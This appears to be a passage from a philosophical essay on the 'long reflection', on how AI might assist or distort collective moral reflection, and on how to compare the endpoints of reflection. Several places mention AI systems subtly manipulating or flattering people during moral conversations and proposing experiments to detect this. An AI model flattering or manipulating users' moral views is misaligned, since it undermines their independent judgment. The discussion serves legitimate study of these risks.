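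A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a related worry about society as a whole. The commenter argues that moral progress came from ideas spreading through a large network of people with different blind spots. If people hand much of their thinking to AI, a few prolific systems that tend to give similar answers could dominate that network. Society could then have fewer ways to escape a local optimum, even if the AI reasons better than most people.

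### Many reflections before anyone acts

A country can't restart its history, but an AI could run the same reflection many times. It could present the arguments in different orders or begin from different moral theories, and nobody would have to live under the results. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he described giving an AI its values as superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and looking for what has the most coherent support among them.

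The landscape model gives the most encouragement for running the reflection several times. In the small-step simulations of reflective equilibrium, about a third of the end points were global optima. If each run had an independent one-in-three chance of reaching the best view, five runs would have an 87 percent chance of reaching it at least once, and ten runs would have a 98 percent chance. Real runs wouldn't be fully independent, since the same AI would carry them all out and some people might get stuck whatever the order of the arguments. But even a few runs would show that the order mattered if they ended in different views.

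All the runs could still share a fault caused by reflecting in isolation. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that contact with practical problems corrects errors in people's thinking. A firm loses money if it misunderstands its customers, while a philosopher may lose nothing by holding a mistaken theory. The essay warns that if a long reflection also restricted economic growth, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or useful for condemning rivals. Ord denies that he proposed any general ban on new technology, which answers part of this worry. The worry would apply more strongly to simulated reflection, because the simulation's designers also decide what counts as a practical failure.

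### Does talking to AI improve moral judgment?

Most people who reflect on morality with AI will do so in ordinary conversation, and some researchers are designing conversations for this. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER. A user first works through a structured disagreement. A separate language model then analyzes the transcript and shows her where the two sides agreed, where they differed and where they might have found common ground. It also assesses, with evidence from the transcript, how strongly considerations such as harm, fairness and autonomy featured. The prototype is meant to change how the user understands her own values, whichever side she ends up on.

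More familiar AI tools seem less suited to this. *Reflective Computing* (2026) scored technologies on seven dimensions of support for reflection, and twelve AI systems scored low, though no lower than technology designed to persuade. All twelve scored zero on "invitational form," which is roughly whether a system invites people to reflect instead of making them do so. Only one supported reflection over time. The twelve were examples of AI that helps with decisions and writing, so their scores are weak evidence about tools like CONSIDER. But any of these tools could have a problem the study identifies. When an AI drafts or explains something for a person, it can remove her occasion to think about it.

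*Full-Stack Alignment* lists as an open question how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation. An experiment could partly answer it. Researchers would ask people for their views on, say, eating meat, then randomly assign them to an AI that argues for it or one that argues against it. If the two groups moved 10 points in opposite directions, their new views would mostly reflect which AI they had talked to. If both moved 6 points in the same direction, the arguments probably had some effect. Researchers could ask again after six months to see whether the change lasted.

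Even the second result would show only that the outcome didn't depend on which side the AI took. It wouldn't prove that people's views had improved, because both AIs might share a bias. Still, that result is a reasonable minimum to require before relying on such conversations in a larger process.

### Who compares the endpoints?

If many reflections end in different places, someone has to choose among them. They can't rely on how each endpoint looks to those who reached it. In the nobleman's table, each endpoint wins by its own standards. Birth scores 70 and No born rulers scores 10 by the standards of Birth, but by the standards of No born rulers, Birth scores 5 and No born rulers scores 90. If an AI makes the choice, the result depends on the AI's standards, which were among the things the process was supposed to improve.

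Yudkowsky thought his AI might survey the possible starting procedures and the endpoints they lead to, and see whether one stood out as best. He allowed that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He didn't mind this much, as long as people ended up in what he called a "Nice Place to Live." That is sensible if all the endpoints are decent, but we need some standard to judge whether they are.

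MacAskill suggested letting people choose between societies by moving. In a passage quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, he says that emigration from one society to another is at least some evidence that the second is better for the people who move. The essay replies that a society can be pleasant because it lives at others' expense. One that raises no children might be slightly happier than its neighbors and attract their grown children, but it couldn't exist without those neighbors. People also move for higher wages or better weather, so migration is only a rough test of welfare and is even less reliable as a test of justice.

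Ord's fallback is conciliation. *Reading List Preview* mentions a note in which he discusses deals between worldviews that divide up the galaxies. Like Muldoon's bargains, such deals can be made without deciding which view is right. Someone must still decide who takes part, though, and *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that people who enjoy long reflection may conclude that everyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough.

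A bargain can also give people a reason to change their values before bargaining begins. MacAskill gave an example in his 80,000 Hours interview. Suppose many people each care a little about some shared moral good and would agree to pay for it together. If people could edit their own motives, someone who expected such an agreement could remove her concern for the good in advance, leaving her no reason to contribute. If everyone did this, nobody would care about the good anymore. MacAskill used this example to argue that binding rules might still be necessary, but it also suggests that bargainers' values aren't a fixed starting point for the deal.

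### Can people go back?

A person can try out a moral view for an afternoon and then drop it if she only imagines holding it, which is why moral reflection seemed easier to reverse than social reform. But if she comes to believe the view, she will use her new standards to decide whether to go back. The nobleman who has reached No born rulers gives his old view a score of 5, so he won't return to it even if the change was a mistake. Citizens who regret a failed policy may be unable to undo it, but they can still tell that it failed.

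AI could help by predicting how a person would change, so that she can read about the result while she still has her present values, without undergoing the change herself. In terms of Yudkowsky's measure of distance, she would readily accept a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it, and could come to accept a medium-distance one after a long education. But a long-distance conclusion would be incomprehensible to her, so a report on it wouldn't help her decide whether to follow.

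Speed could make mistakes harder to catch. Ord expects the traps in a long reflection to be "slow moving enough that one can learn about them," and would ideally give the process thousands of years. MacAskill thinks AI might make it much shorter. If AI packed 3,000 years of moral debate into one year, an error that would have taken thirty years to expose would last less than four days. The AI systems might well notice it in time, but few people outside the process could, so people would have to trust AI to watch for traps.

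People can at least postpone acting on their conclusions. MacAskill uses the term "lock-out" for decisions that deliberately keep later ones open, such as a rule against settling other star systems before 2100. He admits that such a rule is itself a large decision. It is easier to justify than most, though, because people who expect to want different things from space can all accept a delay, unless they think waiting is itself a mistake.

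### Is moral reflection really a climb?

The landscape model may mislead here, because in it the summit exists whether or not anyone finds it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes alignment research for assuming that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover, and describes coherent extrapolated volition as the purest form of that assumption. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* goes further, arguing that people have values in familiar situations but partly make them up in very unfamiliar ones, and could legitimately do so in more than one way. If that's right, a society that reached one of several acceptable views wouldn't have missed anything higher.

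This is a serious objection to asking how far below the true summit a process has stopped. But a process can still get stuck, because people who create their values can overlook an option they would have preferred by the standards they already have, as the person in the trolley example did. The objection does reduce the number of cases in which being stuck matters.

The model also makes escaping a local optimum look too difficult, since considering a radically different view is far easier than reforming a country, and AI makes it easier still. History gives some reason for optimism too. Ord points out that moral progress over about 3,000 years came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, with no formal structure. He would be cautious about imposing one now, because this could increase the chance of getting stuck. It is hard to know how strongly this record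 supports optimism, since there is only one history and we judge its progress by standards that came from it.

The goal may also be more modest than reaching a summit. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord said that we don't yet need to find out what goodness ultimately is, and only have to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst. A lesser peak would be good enough for that, but it might not be for the later decision about what to do with the rest of the universe, which is why he wants to put that decision off.

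The model can also make reflection look safer than it is, because it assumes that people can at least tell whether the next step is up. *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts this, because people are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, and are easily swayed by flattery, status and plausible arguments. More time won't help people with these flaws much, and an AI that flatters them would make things worse. Ord replied that he is very sympathetic to this view but not fully convinced. He hadn't explicitly thought about many of these flaws when he wrote his book, but he now sees correcting them as part of the long reflection. If so, the early stages should focus less on finding the best values and more on learning which kinds of argument mislead people, which researchers can already study through experiments on people and AI systems.
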